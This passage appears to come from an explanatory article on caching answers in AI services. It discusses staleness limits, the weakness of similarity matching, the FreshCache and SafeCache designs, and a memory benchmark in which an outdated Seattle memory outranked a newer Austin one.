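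The percentages therefore depend on how soon after a change the questions came, and they would be much lower in ordinary use. If a price changes at a constant average rate of once a day, an answer less than an hour old is wrong at most about 4% of the time. A one-hour limit may be good enough for such a price, but customers who ask just after a change can still get the old price.

For this robot, the safest rule is not to store volatile answers, which added about 0.3 s to the median response time, and only for volatile questions. The word list is the weaker part of the design, because the answer to a volatile question that contains none of the listed words gets stored, just like the answer to a question about the warranty. Huang and colleagues therefore advise marking too many questions as volatile rather than too few, since a needless mark only adds some computing.

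### Why a similar question is not enough

These services find a stored answer by turning each question into a list of numbers and measuring how close two lists are. This score measures only how similar the questions are, so it doesn't reflect changes in the world. "What discounts are available today?" perfectly matches the same question asked yesterday, even though the answer may have changed overnight. Requiring a closer match can't prevent this error, because the match is already exact.

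FreshCache, a system by Mansoor and colleagues, applies a similarity test and a separate limit on the risk of staleness. In their comparison, the share of reused answers based on changed pages fell by 11.6 percentage points when they added the risk limit to a similarity test.

A similarity test can also wrongly match two questions when nothing has changed. For example, a question about the price of an iPhone 16 looks much like one about the iPhone 16 Pro. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 misleading pairs of this kind, and their similarity test accepted all of them. Its threshold was a lenient 0.40, whereas the showroom robot requires at least 0.90. A second program, which compared the names in the two questions, rejected 15 of the 20 pairs.

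Worse, a question can contain the outdated assumption. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memories, includes a user who had lived in Seattle for years and later mentioned settling into a new place in Austin. For a question about neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the search ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best memory about Austin tenth. The search worked as designed, since the old memory was the closest match to the question.

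*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCache, a system that uses query similarity only to find a candidate stored answer. SafeCache then lists the conditions under which that answer is safe to reuse, such as whom it concerns, what that person may access and what evidence supports it. It compares these conditions with the new request, then reuses the answer, has a second program verify it, or generates a new one.

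SafeCache averages the mismatches but checks separately for outright contradictions, any of which rules out direct reuse. If four conditions match perfectly and the fifth fails completely, the average mismatch is only 0.2, which might pass. But if the fifth condition is that the user has permission to view a file, its failure should prevent direct reuse however well the other four match.

This comparison depends on what the new request and its context contain. If a discount ended this morning and neither shows that, all the conditions appear to hold. To detect the change, the system has to look up the current discount or receive a notice that it has ended. Without either, the only protection is an expiry limit.
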